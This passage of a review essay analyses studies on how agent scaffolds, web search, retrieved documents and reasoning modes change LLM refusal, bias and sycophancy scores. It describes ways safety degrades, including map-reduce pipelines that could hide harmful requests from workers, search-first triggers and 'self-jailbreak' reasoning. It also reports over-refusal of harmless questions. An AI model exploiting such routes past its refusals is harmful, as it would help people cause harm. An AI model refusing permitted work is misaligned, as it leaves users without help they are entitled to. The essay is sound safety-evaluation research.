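| Map-reduce, views not mentioned | 46.0% | 35.8% |

Not seeing the user's views would explain why Llama 4 improved, since it had less to agree with. Opus agreed with the user more when it passed the views on than when it saw the whole question at once. But Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and the models determined which questions fell into each group. They may have mentioned politics mainly on political questions, where sycophancy is more common anyway. The last step also included the full question, so the user's views were never completely hidden.

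Averages can also hide changes within a single test. On the control questions about AI, the score under map-reduce moved by only 0.8 points, but 30.9% of individual verdicts changed.

### How map-reduce loses the answer options

Most of the map-reduce loss comes from multiple-choice questions, which may be because of how the scaffold splits them. In an invented BBQ-style example, a boy and a girl get their maths tests back, and one of them has failed. The model has to say who failed, and its options are the boy, the girl and "cannot be determined", which is correct.

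1. The model receives the whole question with its options and writes several sub-questions. One might be "Which student seems to have struggled?"
2. Each sub-question goes to a separate call, known as a worker. The worker sees its own sub-question but not the original question, and usually not the options.
3. The worker answers. Nothing in front of it offers "cannot be determined" as a choice, so it may guess.
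4. A final call, the reducer, receives the original question, the options and the workers' answers, and picks an option. If the workers have guessed, it may adopt their guess.

Gringras recorded the text passed between calls in 150 map-reduce runs. Markers for answer options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the first step and 75 of the 150 to the reducer, but in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third. Some questions had no options, but where options existed, they almost never reached the workers.

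To test whether this caused the loss, Gringras added the options to every worker's prompt, with a note to take them into account. Five models answered the same 200 questions, half from BBQ and half from TruthfulQA.

| Model | Direct, safe of 200 | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
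| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Missing options therefore explain most of the loss for three models, some of it for GPT-5.2 and apparently none for Llama 4. These estimates are rough, since the interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 4% to 67% and the added note may have helped independently.

Making several calls does not seem harmful in itself. In a separate experiment, three worker calls each received the full question, and a fourth call then combined their answers. On multiple-choice questions, models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 with this setup, the same number as with direct prompting.

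Much of the 7.3-point drop is therefore partly an artefact of multiple-choice tests, because real users rarely supply options. The underlying problem could still matter outside tests, because a scaffold that splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts might leave no worker with enough information to recognise the harm. Llama 4's lower refusal rate under map-reduce is consistent with that, but Gringras did not test it.

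### Longer reasoning and stricter review

Scaffolds often make a model write more before it answers, so extra reasoning could explain the losses. Gringras tested this with a chain-of-thought prompt, asking the model to reason step by step while keeping the system prompt, question and options the same. The test used 200 questions: 100 from TruthfulQA, 50 from BBQ and 50 from the control.

| Change from direct prompting, in points | Chain of thought | Map-reduce |
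|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +5.5 | −10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +2.5 | −13.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +1.2 | −5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.4 | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.4 | −30.0 |

The map-reduce figures come from a separate run with its own baseline, but the gap is far too wide for this difference to explain it. Reasoning alone does not reproduce the map-reduce loss. But the test included no harmful requests or tools, so it cannot show how reasoning between actions affects refusal.

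The wording of the extra steps mattered more than their number. Gringras built three chains that each made four calls and differed only in how strictly they told the model to review its answer. The mildest chain changed BBQ accuracy by less than four points in every model. An aggressive review for bias lowered it in all six models, by 2.3 points (Opus) to 22 points (Mistral). Most of the loss came on questions where the passage gave the answer. The share of "unknown" responses to these questions rose from 9.4% with direct prompting to 31.6% with the aggressive review. An aggressive review for misconceptions, however, raised TruthfulQA accuracy by up to 18.7 points.

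A result for "multi-agent scaffolds" depends heavily on the second agent's prompt. An evaluator could make the same architecture look helpful or harmful by changing a few sentences in that prompt.

### The effect of the question format

Gringras measured the effect of format by giving five models 220 questions, once with answer options and once without. The scoring method changed along with the format.

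| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The control has only ten questions, so its small difference is weak evidence. Without answer options, models looked safer on the three safety tests but did worse on general knowledge, which makes sense if the options help a model recognise an answer it could not produce alone. In the sycophancy test, however, one option is the answer the user wants to hear, and seeing it may make a model more likely to choose it.

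The question format can change which model looks safer. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy more often than Opus in multiple-choice form (57.1% against 42.1%), but Opus resisted it more often in open-ended form (75.0% against 60.0%). Benchmarks usually offer options, while agents usually write freely, so a difference between a published benchmark score and an agent's behaviour may reflect the change of format and scoring more than the effect of the scaffold.

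### What a keyword count would have found

An earlier version of the study used a program that looked for typical refusal phrases. On the same 11,622 responses, its verdicts agreed poorly with the judge model's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Gringras then checked five exploratory findings under both scoring methods, and only the first of these held up without correction:

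- Map-reduce reduced unnecessary refusals, by 15.3 points according to keywords and 13.7 according to the judge.
- A measure of three-way agreement collapsed by 28.6 points according to keywords but did not change at all according to the judge.
- DeepSeek's handling of borderline requests appeared to soften by 14.2 points. The judge found a change of 3.6 points in the other direction.
- Information seemed to leak in 39.3% of the scaffold's internal calls. The judge put the figure at 4.4%.
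- Models seemed to fall into three distinct types according to where in the scaffold they refused. The judge found that pattern only for clear-cut requests.

Scoring rules based on keywords work tolerably on short chat replies, where a refusal tends to open with a stock phrase. Agents write long passages of analysis, which a keyword rule can mistake for partial compliance. Adding a scaffold may therefore introduce scoring errors that look like effects of the scaffold.

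### Small trials with production frameworks

Gringras wrote the scaffolds in the main experiment, so they may differ from those that companies use. A smaller trial therefore used three popular frameworks for building agents: LangChain, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Each configuration answered only 50 questions, so a single answer changes its score by two percentage points.

DeepSeek's BBQ score fell four points, or two answers, with LangChain's own map-reduce, which lets the workers see the original question. On the same 50 questions, it fell 28 points with Gringras's version. This fits the explanation that lost context causes the drop, and it suggests that designs called "map-reduce" can have very different effects. A LangChain chain that repeatedly reviewed answers for bias lowered the score by 24 points, while handing the question from one agent to another in OpenAI's SDK lowered it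 by six. In CrewAI, a team of three agents answered 48 questions correctly and a team of two answered 42.

Two bugs nearly produced false findings in this trial. The scoring program looked for a capital letter as the chosen option, so it counted the "I" in "I can determine that..." as an answer. This inflated the gap between two frameworks from 15 points to 48. The other bug left out the answer options, so no model ever chose "unknown", which looked like a large rise in bias. Gringras found both errors by reading the raw prompts and replies.

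### Five harnesses on everyday tasks

A more recent benchmark tests current models in the harnesses that people use. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) announced results for 12 models in November. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) extended the trial in December to 19 models and 84,600 attempts. Five harnesses (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes, OpenClaw and Pi) ran the same 100 tasks. The OpenClaw Foundation, which led the work, develops OpenClaw.

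The requests are ordinary, such as choosing a restaurant for four friends from a folder of emails, receipts and saved web pages. In that task, the agent must not reveal a private family note or suggest a place that conflicts with a guest's allergy. Ninety tasks have written criteria for a judge model, and 381 of the 721 criteria concern safety. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent takes care during legitimate work, not whether it refuses harmful work.

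The table gives averages over the 18 models that ran in every harness.

| Harness | Passed every check | Failed a safety criterion | Same, without runs that failed everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi | 44.7% | 17.4% | 15.7% |
| Hermes | 43.0% | 16.8% | 16.5% |
| OpenClaw | 43.0% | 17.0% | 16.6% |
| Claude Code | 42.4% | 18.1% | 16.3% |
| Codex | 42.2% | 16.1% | 15.8% |

On average, safety depended heavily on the choice of model and only slightly on the harness. The share of attempts that failed a safety criterion ranged from 9.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 26.1% for GLM-5.3 Flash.

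The last column matters because an agent that produces nothing can fail a safety criterion, which can exaggerate the differences between harnesses. Muse Wonder Full, a model from Meta, failed a safety criterion in 26.0% of attempts in Claude Code and 10.3% in Pi. But 18.9% of its attempts in Claude Code failed every criterion on the task, which Koc and colleagues treat as a sign that the agent delivered no work. Excluding those attempts lowers the Claude Code rate to about 9%, slightly below the rate in Pi. Excluding such attempts also narrows the range across harnesses for Gemini 4 Carbon, from 15.6–27.3% to about 14–17.5%.

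Not all of the remaining failures are harmful acts. On one task, 646 of 846 attempts failed because the proposed plan did not deal with a child's school pickup, and omitting any mention of it was enough to fail. The judge was also too strict in the sample people checked, where they agreed with only 10 of its 17 failing verdicts on safety criteria.

Harnesses had a larger effect on whether agents finished the work. For a typical model, the pass rate differed by 8.3 points between the best and worst harness. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 64.7% of attempts in Hermes and 53.2% in Claude Code. Each harness has its own prompts, tools and software, and the trial cannot show which of these caused the differences.

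### More skill can mean more harm

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) measured more directly how scaffolds affect skill. GAIA is a test made up of research questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Five models attempted 139 of its questions, three times each, in a ReAct loop and in two scaffolds with more structure. One split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the other wrote a plan and then carried it out.

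On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 points between scaffolds. This excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points. The ReAct agent, which did worst, had a web browser instead of the search tool and text editor that the other two had, so part of the gap may come from the tools. Other models were less sensitive to the scaffold, and GPT-5.5's accuracy varied by only four to six points. Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds on the hard questions than the smaller Claude models did, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold.

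These differences in skill affect any safety test that counts completed harm. An agent completes a harmful task only if it tries and then succeeds:

P(harm completed) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

Suppose a model attempts 30% of harmful tasks in each of two scaffolds, but succeeds in 40% of its attempts in the first and 68% in the second. It then completes 12% of the harmful tasks in the first scaffold and about 20% in the second. An evaluator who counted only completed harm would conclude that the second scaffold had weakened the model's refusals, even though the model was equally willing to attempt the tasks in both. The evaluator could also miss a real increase in refusals. If a better scaffold made the model attempt only 20% of the tasks but succeed in 60% of those attempts, it would still complete 12% of the tasks, the same as in the first scaffold.

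## Search access and retrieved text

The ReAct agent in Gringras's experiment could search only its own prompt, so the model never read anything new. A real search tool brings in text that neither the user nor the developer wrote. Refusals could weaken when the model sees that it can search, when it writes a query, or when it reads the results. The tool's schema may prompt a call, the query may itself be harmful, and the results may supply dangerous facts or draw the model's attention away from the request. An experiment that only switches search on introduces all of these changes at once, so it can't separate their effects.

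### No retrieval, Wikipedia and the open web

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025; first titled *Safety Devolution in AI Agents*) tested five models with and without search. Four were small open-weight models with 3 to 7 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Mistral), and the fifth was GPT-4o-mini. All five date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

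Each model answered directly, then as an agent that could search Wikipedia, and finally as an agent that could search the open web. The agents chose whether to search. The table averages the published refusal rates over the five models. Its open-web figures are for the agent built with the same software as the Wikipedia agent.

| Average refusal rate | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, safety prompt | Open web | Open web, safety prompt |
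|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (bias) | 90% | 70% | 82% | 63% | 76% |
| AIR-Bench (bias) | 75% | 53% | 61% | 52% | 58% |
| XSTest (harm) | 97% | 80% | 85% | 78% | 86% |
| SafeArena (harm) | 84% | 63% | 72% | 61% | 70% |

Most of the drop in refusals appears with Wikipedia alone. Adding the open web lowers the refusal rate by another 7 points on BBQ and by about 2 points or less on the other tests, so dangerous web pages cannot be the main cause. The safety prompts instructed the agent to consider ethical and legal concerns before writing a query and to check its answer afterwards. On average, these prompts recovered between a quarter and three-fifths of the lost refusals, although Yu, Stroebl and colleagues conclude that such prompts fail.

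The abstract also states that agents built on safety-trained models "often behave more unsafely than uncensored models without retrieval". The uncensored models are versions with the refusal direction removed. A judge model scored every response from 1 to 5, where 5 is the safest.

| Safety score | Normal model, no retrieval | Uncensored model, no retrieval | Wikipedia agent | Web agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
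| BBQ, Qwen | 4.40 | 1.89 | 3.32 | 2.94 |
| BBQ, Llama | 3.90 | 3.68 | 2.85 | 3.05 |
| BBQ, Gemma | 4.83 | 4.39 | 2.22 | 2.88 |
| BBQ, Mistral | 4.48 | 4.33 | 3.74 | 3.59 |
| SafeArena, Qwen | 4.82 | 2.72 | 3.78 | 3.75 |
| SafeArena, Llama | 4.71 | 3.56 | 4.29 | 4.18 |
| SafeArena, Gemma | 4.44 | 2.91 | 4.01 | 3.79 |
| SafeArena, Mistral | 4.16 | 3.34 | 3.62 | 3.25 |

On BBQ, the claim holds for Llama, Gemma and Mistral but not for Qwen. On SafeArena, it fails for Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and Mistral's web agent is about level with the uncensored model. On XSTest, every agent scored higher than its uncensored counterpart. The claim therefore holds mostly for bias, and even there the comparison is less alarming than it sounds, because removing refusal hardly changed the BBQ scores of Llama, Gemma and Mistral.

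BBQ is also a questionable test of agents that search. The researchers shortened its scenarios to questions such as "Are men or women more likely to be secretaries?", so an agent that looks up employment statistics may lose points for an accurate answer. In one of their examples, the Wikipedia agent stressed that most victims of domestic violence are women. The researchers describe this answer as statistically supported but liable to reinforce a stereotype.

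In further tests with Llama, a single retrieved document caused most of the drop in safety. More documents and more rounds of searching made only a small difference, and better search results did not make the agent less safe. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues attribute the drop to the mere presence of retrieved text. But their agents always had a search tool and an agent's instructions too, and no condition offered the tool with empty results, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the text from that of the agent setup.

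Retrieval reduced refusals less in larger models. With the Wikipedia agent, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model's refusal rate on SafeArena was 58 points lower than without retrieval, and the 27-billion-parameter model's was 21 points lower. On XSTest, the drops were 31 and 6 points, respectively.

### Documents without a search tool

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software finds documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. In its simplest form, the model has no tool to call, so RAG experiments can test the effect of reading documents separately from the effect of calling tools. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) found that Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without documents and 7.9% of the time with safe documents. They suggest that safety training did not prepare the model for an instruction to combine information from sources.

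In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) controlled what the documents contained. They wrote harmful questions that Wikipedia articles can answer and asked five models 346 of them. The table shows how often the models gave the correct, harmful answer.

| Correct answers to harmful questions | No documents | Includes the answer | Same topic, no answer | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
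| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

A correct answer is not always unsafe, so three other models judged safety separately. By their judgments, unsafe answers were also most common when the documents included the answer and least common when the documents were random. Only Qwen gave clearly more unsafe answers when the documents were on the same topic, though Phi gave slightly more.

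Extra text alone therefore does not make these models less safe. But the models often replied that the random documents lacked the information, so the low rate with those documents is not a sign of caution. For example, Phi-4 refused one question on ethical grounds when it had no documents, but when given documents about gardening, it said only that they did not cover the subject.

### Separating the page from the tool

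AgentREVEAL, which Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, introduced in May, compares the same web page with and without a tool. The same team had studied how models decide whether to call a tool. Here they take that decision out of the experiment by naming the page in the request. They paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real pages and tested eight open-weight models in four conditions:

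- **Control:** the model receives only the harmful request.
- **Inline:** the prompt contains the text of the page, and the model has no tool.
- **Agent:** the user asks the model to fetch the page and carry out the harmful request based on it.
- **DEFER:** the user first asks the model to fetch the page, and makes the harmful request in the next message.

GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 (safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The last row of the table comes from a further test in which the page was unrelated to the request.

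| Condition | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| Control | 1.80 |
| Inline | 2.47 |
| DEFER | 2.44 |
| Agent | 2.66 |
| Agent, unrelated page | 1.72 |

The score rises by 0.86 points on average from Control to Agent. Putting the page in the prompt without a tool (Inline) accounts for 0.67 of those points, and adding the tool accounts for the other 0.19. Only five of the eight models scored higher with the tool than without it. For these eight models, reading a relevant page seems to matter more than having a tool to fetch it. However, the Inline prompt also tells the model to base its answer on the page, so the 0.67 points include the effect of that instruction.

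The increase disappeared when the model still used the tool but fetched an unrelated page. The effect might depend on relevant text. The model might also have been unable to do what the user asked "based on the content" of an unrelated page, as with the random documents in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's experiment.

The order of events also made some difference. Seven of the eight models were less harmful in DEFER than in Agent, and the average reduction across all eight was 0.22 points. Nawal and colleagues call this commitment bias, meaning that a model that has already acted on a harmful request by fetching a page is less likely to refuse afterwards. In DEFER, the fetch answers an innocent request, so the model has not yet committed to anything harmful. Part of the benefit may come from the longer conversation, because adding an unrelated exchange before the Agent prompt produced about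 35% of the improvement. Five of six commercial models also did better with DEFER, but the sixth, DeepSeek-V3, did worse.

### When a safety page makes the answer worse

The pages in AgentREVEAL ranged from warnings against the harmful act to instructions for it. In the Agent condition, pages that opposed the act raised the average score from 1.80 to 2.25, a result Nawal and colleagues call the Safe Source Paradox. Pages that enabled the act raised the score to 2.91. In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat without a page, but wrote one after reading a guide to evacuating a building.

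The reported 25% increase is the relative change in an average score, from 1.80 to 2.25, so it does not mean that 25% more answers were harmful. The increase was statistically reliable in five of the eight models. In six commercial models, it was under 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, and 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models.

The average also depends heavily on Qwen2.5 models, which make up four of the eight open-weight models. Their scores rose by 0.70 points on average with opposing pages, compared with 0.20 for the other four. This partly reconciles AgentREVEAL with RAG-Safety-Bench, where documents on the same topic clearly harmed only Qwen.

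The harmful details in the answers often did not appear on the page. When the researchers masked topic-specific words but left the page's warnings in place, the model went back to refusing. They infer that the page makes the topic prominent and the model supplies the dangerous details from its training. Warning and instruction pages also differ in length, source and vocabulary, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the page author's attitude.

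If this explanation is right, filtering out dangerous pages will not solve the problem. The filter model Llama Guard flagged only 39% of the pages that directly enabled harm and 19% of those that opposed it. Replacing pages with summaries still left the harm score 0.58 points above Control. Dropping irrelevant pages would not help either, because the relevant pages, which make search useful, cause the increase in harm.

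### Searching before refusing

In the Oxford-led study of reinforcement learning for search, Yang and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 and one small Llama model to answer factual questions by writing their own search queries. Without special prompting, the trained models refused harmful requests about as strongly as the originals, scoring about 92 out of 100 for Qwen and 97 for Llama. Qwen often searched for something harmless instead, such as the legal consequences of money laundering. Llama's refusals were less reassuring, because it still wrote harmful queries in a substantial share of cases.

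The researchers then used a simple trigger that made the model search before it could refuse. The trained models now tended to write a series of harmful queries, while the original models more often searched for something safe and stopped. The safety score for queries fell by up to 68.6 points for Qwen and 69.6 for Llama, on a scale from 0 to 100. Refusal fell by up to 23.8 points and the safety of the whole response by up to 31.8.

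Yang and colleagues describe the fall of about 69 points as relative to the original models, but training alone probably did not cause all of it. In a later experiment, the original models scored only 36 (Qwen) and 28 (Llama) for query safety, so neither score could have fallen by 69 points. The largest falls therefore seem to combine the effects of the trigger and the training. The trained models still scored lower than the originals when both received the trigger.

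Searching before a refusal led to more harmful queries than searching after one, but the trained models still wrote harmful queries when the researchers supplied a refusal sentence and then started a search. The first result seems to conflict with DEFER, where fetching first made the answer safer. The results may differ because DEFER's fetch came before the model had seen anything harmful, whereas these searches were already a response to the harmful request.

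The training reward may explain this. Queries that closely match the question usually find the right answer, so training reinforces them. If the question is harmful, a closely matching query is harmful too. As training went on, accuracy rose, queries under the trigger became less safe, and the model's activations moved towards a direction associated with harmful searches.

### Penalising harmful searches during training

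Yang and colleagues propose a penalty based on that direction. Before training, they find the direction, d, from the original model's harmful and harmless searches, in the same way that researchers find a refusal direction. During training, a frozen copy of the original model reads each run up to the start of the query, which gives the activations h. The reward becomes:

reward = task reward − λ × max(0, cos(h, d))

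Here cos is the cosine similarity of h and d, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A search that points away from the harmful direction receives no penalty. With λ = 16, a cosine of 0.04 reduces the search's reward by 0.64 points.

The training used only harmless questions. About 10% of Qwen's searches and 14% of Llama's still fell slightly on the harmful side, which was enough for the penalty to work. Within 200 training steps, query safety returned to the original models' level with little loss of accuracy. A penalty based on a random direction had no effect. But the original models were far from safe under the trigger, so matching them is a modest goal. The researchers also tested the penalty only against the trigger they had used to find the problem.

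*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards the agent for each query that a judge model labels safe and penalises it for each one labelled unsafe. The agent also earns reward for final answers that are both safe and helpful. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, and on ordinary trivia questions. PPO and GRPO are common reinforcement learning algorithms.

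| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful answers | Correct trivia answers |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 14.3% | 39.2% |
| Documents always supplied | 51.0% | 48.8% |
| Optional search, no extra training | 27.3% | 45.5% |
| Trained for accuracy with PPO | 36.3% | 54.9% |
| Trained for accuracy with GRPO | 20.0% | 54.7% |
| Trained for accuracy and safety with PPO | 0.2% | 54.9% |

Supplying documents every time caused more harm than letting the model choose whether to search, which again suggests that the retrieved text matters more than access to the tool. Training for accuracy raised harm with PPO but lowered it with GRPO, so it does not always make an agent's answers less safe. Yang and colleagues found GRPO more damaging than PPO, but they measured queries under their trigger.

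Safety training nearly eliminated harmful answers without reducing accuracy, partly by making the agent search less often. The agent searched on 4.9% of the harmful requests, compared with 68.6% after PPO training for accuracy alone. The smaller 3-billion-parameter model improved less and still gave harmful answers to 15% of the requests. Filtering unsafe documents out of the 7-billion-parameter model's search results only lowered its rate of harmful answers from 36.3% to 35.2%.

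### Deep-research agents

A deep-research agent plans a project, searches many times and writes a long report. In *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built such agents on models they had also tested in chat. They then added the parts of one agent, WebThinker, step by step to the open-weight model QwQ-32B.

| QwQ-32B | Complied with harmful requests | Harm score |
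|---|---|---|
| Alone | 7% | 0.01 |
| Research role in the prompt | 16% | 1.70 |
| Role and web access | 19% | 1.99 |
| Role, web access and long examples | 23% | 1.96 |
| Full WebThinker agent | 42% | 2.31 |

Web access added only 3 points to compliance, while the full agent's multi-step process added 19. When the researchers removed retrieval from the full agent, compliance stayed about the same but the harm score fell to 1.71. Search therefore seems to have made the reports more dangerous without making the model much more likely to write them.

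The compliance figures are all supposed to come from a judge model, but the 7% for QwQ-32B on its own matches a keyword count reported elsewhere in the study, where the judge's figure is zero. The two methods can give very different results for long reports. For an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B, the compliance rate was 77% by keyword count and 10% by the judge. With GPT-5.4, the judge's figure rose from zero in chat to 10% in WebThinker.

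*SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models and agents on hazardous science questions. Its harm score, which has a maximum of 5, combines how dangerous the question is, how usable the answer is, and how much the answer adds to public knowledge. Refusals score zero. Each cell gives the chat result first, then the agent result.

| Model and agent | Refused harmful questions | Average harm score | Refused harmless questions |
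|---|---|---|---|
| o3, OpenAI's agent | 82.2% → 45.0% | 0.60 → 1.60 | 16.8% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's agent | 58.0% → 63.1% | 0.97 → 1.86 | 22.8% → 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, WebThinker | 53.7% → 12.1% | 1.33 → 2.52 | 54.7% → 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, DeerFlow | 53.7% → 25.8% | 1.33 → 1.63 | 54.7% → 0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, WebThinker | 64.9% → 59.2% | 0.98 → 1.12 | 16.8% → 13.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, DeerFlow | 64.9% → 52.5% | 0.98 → 0.66 | 16.8% → 88.3% |

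Agents usually refused less, but the size of the change depended on both the model and the agent. Most of the agents' refusal rates are multiples of 1/120, which suggests the agents received only a sample of the 2,400 harmful questions. The refusal rate for o3 fell by far more than sampling alone could explain.

Li and colleagues report that Gemini refused slightly more often as an agent than in chat, but that its answers were more harmful when it complied, averaging 3.01 compared with 2.33. These figures are inconsistent with the overall score of 1.86, because an agent that refuses 63.1% of questions and averages 3.01 on the rest should score about 1.11 overall. A refusal rate near 38% would be consistent with 1.86, and would mean that Gemini also refused less often as an agent.

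DeerFlow with Qwen3.5-35B had a lower harm score than the same model in chat, but the agent refused 88% of harmless questions, and its answers to harmful questions scored close to the minimum for usability. It was probably failing at the task, so the lower harm score is weak evidence that it was more cautious.

### What search improves

Search clearly improves accuracy. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues had a judge model score Llama's factual answers from 1 to 5. Wikipedia raised the average score from 2.15 to 2.95, and web search raised it from 3.30 to 3.68 on a different set of questions. In RAG-Safety-Bench, models answered 4% to 10% of ordinary questions correctly without documents and 82% to 92% when a document contained the answer. When the documents also included distracting material, the models answered only 20% to 33% correctly.

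Poor search results can make answers worse. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that Google failed to answer correctly, Zhan and colleagues found that always supplying documents lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 26% to 18%. Tests like this one measure factual accuracy, which is narrower than truthfulness. They don't show whether search makes a model more willing to correct a user's false belief or admit uncertainty.

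There is less evidence that search makes models more careful. On 250 harmless prompts, Llama's safety score was about the same with web search as without it. The agent that Zhan and colleagues trained for safety gave more helpful safe answers to harmful requests, for example by offering legal context or safer alternatives. On StrongREJECT, its safe answers averaged 2.65 out of 4 for helpfulness, compared with 2.15 for the original model without search. But the agent rarely searched on those requests, so most of the improvement must come from its training, which directly rewarded helpful safe answers.

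## Reasoning switched on and off

Some models can answer either immediately or after a passage of reasoning, which developers often call thinking. Sending such a model the same request in both modes isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing a reasoning model with a different model that doesn't reason, although the two modes may have had different safety training. Thinking makes some models refuse more harmful requests and others fewer. In agents, the effect also depends on how an attack reaches the model.

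### Thinking in chat

*SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3 models of different sizes with thinking on and off, using 1,128 harmful queries balanced by topic and severity. Thinking made the mid-sized models safer. They refused more often, and their answers were less dangerous and harder to put into practice. But thinking made the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and the largest (235 billion) riskier. Gao and colleagues attribute the largest model's result to an "always-help" tendency, in which the model treats a malicious question as if it had a legitimate purpose. However, they tested only one model of that size, so its result may come from its training and not its size.

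Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, found that thinking made mid-sized Qwen3 models less safe. They tested the models on 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, which includes harmful requests disguised to get around safety training, and used Llama Guard to judge the answers.

| Harmful answers | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4% | 41.4% |
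| Qwen3-14B | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.9% | 41.5% |

Both studies tested the same family of models, so their different prompts may explain why the results disagree. Reasoning can help a model identify a plainly harmful question, but it may lead the model to treat a disguised one as harmless. This is only a guess, because the studies also used different judges and neither switched thinking on and off for both kinds of prompt.

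Mao and colleagues also found that 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's unsafe answers followed reasoning that first identified the harm and then overrode that judgement, a pattern they call self-jailbreak. In every model whose self-jailbreaks they classified, the justification in more than half of cases was that adding a warning would make an answer acceptable. In most of the others, it was that the user might have an innocent motive, for example that someone who asked how to build a bomb might be a student.

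These shares do not show that the reasoning caused the harm. If a model mentions the risk in nearly every passage of reasoning, most of its failures will include such a mention, whatever their cause. The on/off comparison is better evidence that reasoning contributes to the harm, but it does not show which part of the reasoning is responsible.

### How much the written reasoning decides

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested whether models use their reasoning to decide whether to refuse. It studied four open-weight models in chat: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. The tests used 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them disguised, and 2,885 harmless prompts that tend to provoke mistaken refusals.

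First, they recorded the model's activations at the first token of its reasoning and trained a simple classifier on them to predict whether the model would eventually refuse or comply. The classifier achieved an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, while one given only the text of that token did little better than guessing. So the model's internal state when it begins to reason already largely predicts whether it will refuse.

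The second experiment cut the reasoning short. For each prompt, the researchers generated eight passages of reasoning, kept the first 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of each one, and generated eight final answers from each cut. If a share q of the answers from one cut are refusals, their disagreement is

disagreement = 4q(1 − q)

This measure of disagreement is 0 when all the answers agree, 0.19 when 95% of them agree, and 1 when they split evenly. After a fifth of the reasoning, the average was below 0.2 in every model. The later reasoning therefore rarely changed the outcome.

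The third experiment compared thinking with no thinking, using 32 answers per prompt in each mode. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same majority verdict, depending on the model and the set of prompts. Where thinking changed the verdict, Qwen, Olmo and Phi tended to comply more with both harmless and harmful requests, while GPT-OSS tended to refuse more of both. No model improved on both kinds of request. Forcing the models to reason past their normal stopping point made little further difference.

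Ri and colleagues conclude that the reasoning mostly rationalises a decision the model has already reached. The third experiment supports a weaker conclusion. Changing the verdict on up to 30% of prompts is a substantial effect, even if it isn't an improvement. The first fifth of the reasoning may also affect the verdict, since the second experiment always left it in place. And an outcome can be predictable in advance without being settled, particularly when a prompt is clearly harmful or clearly harmless. There is stronger evidence that reasoning doesn't help these models distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones than that it has no effect.

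In a fourth experiment, three commercial models labelled each sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or towards neither. Only 15% to 34% of the passages contained a swing from one side to the other. The researchers then generated 100 answers from just before each swing and 100 from just after it. Between 71% and 92% of swings made no statistically significant difference to the answers, though samples of this size would miss small shifts. When a swing did have a significant effect, it nearly always moved the answers in the same direction as the swing.

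This complicates the account of self-jailbreak. A model that writes "the user could be a student" may be explaining a decision it would have reached anyway. But some sentences in the reasoning affect the answer, and thinking raised the rate of harmful answers in Mao and colleagues' experiment.

### Training models to reason about rules

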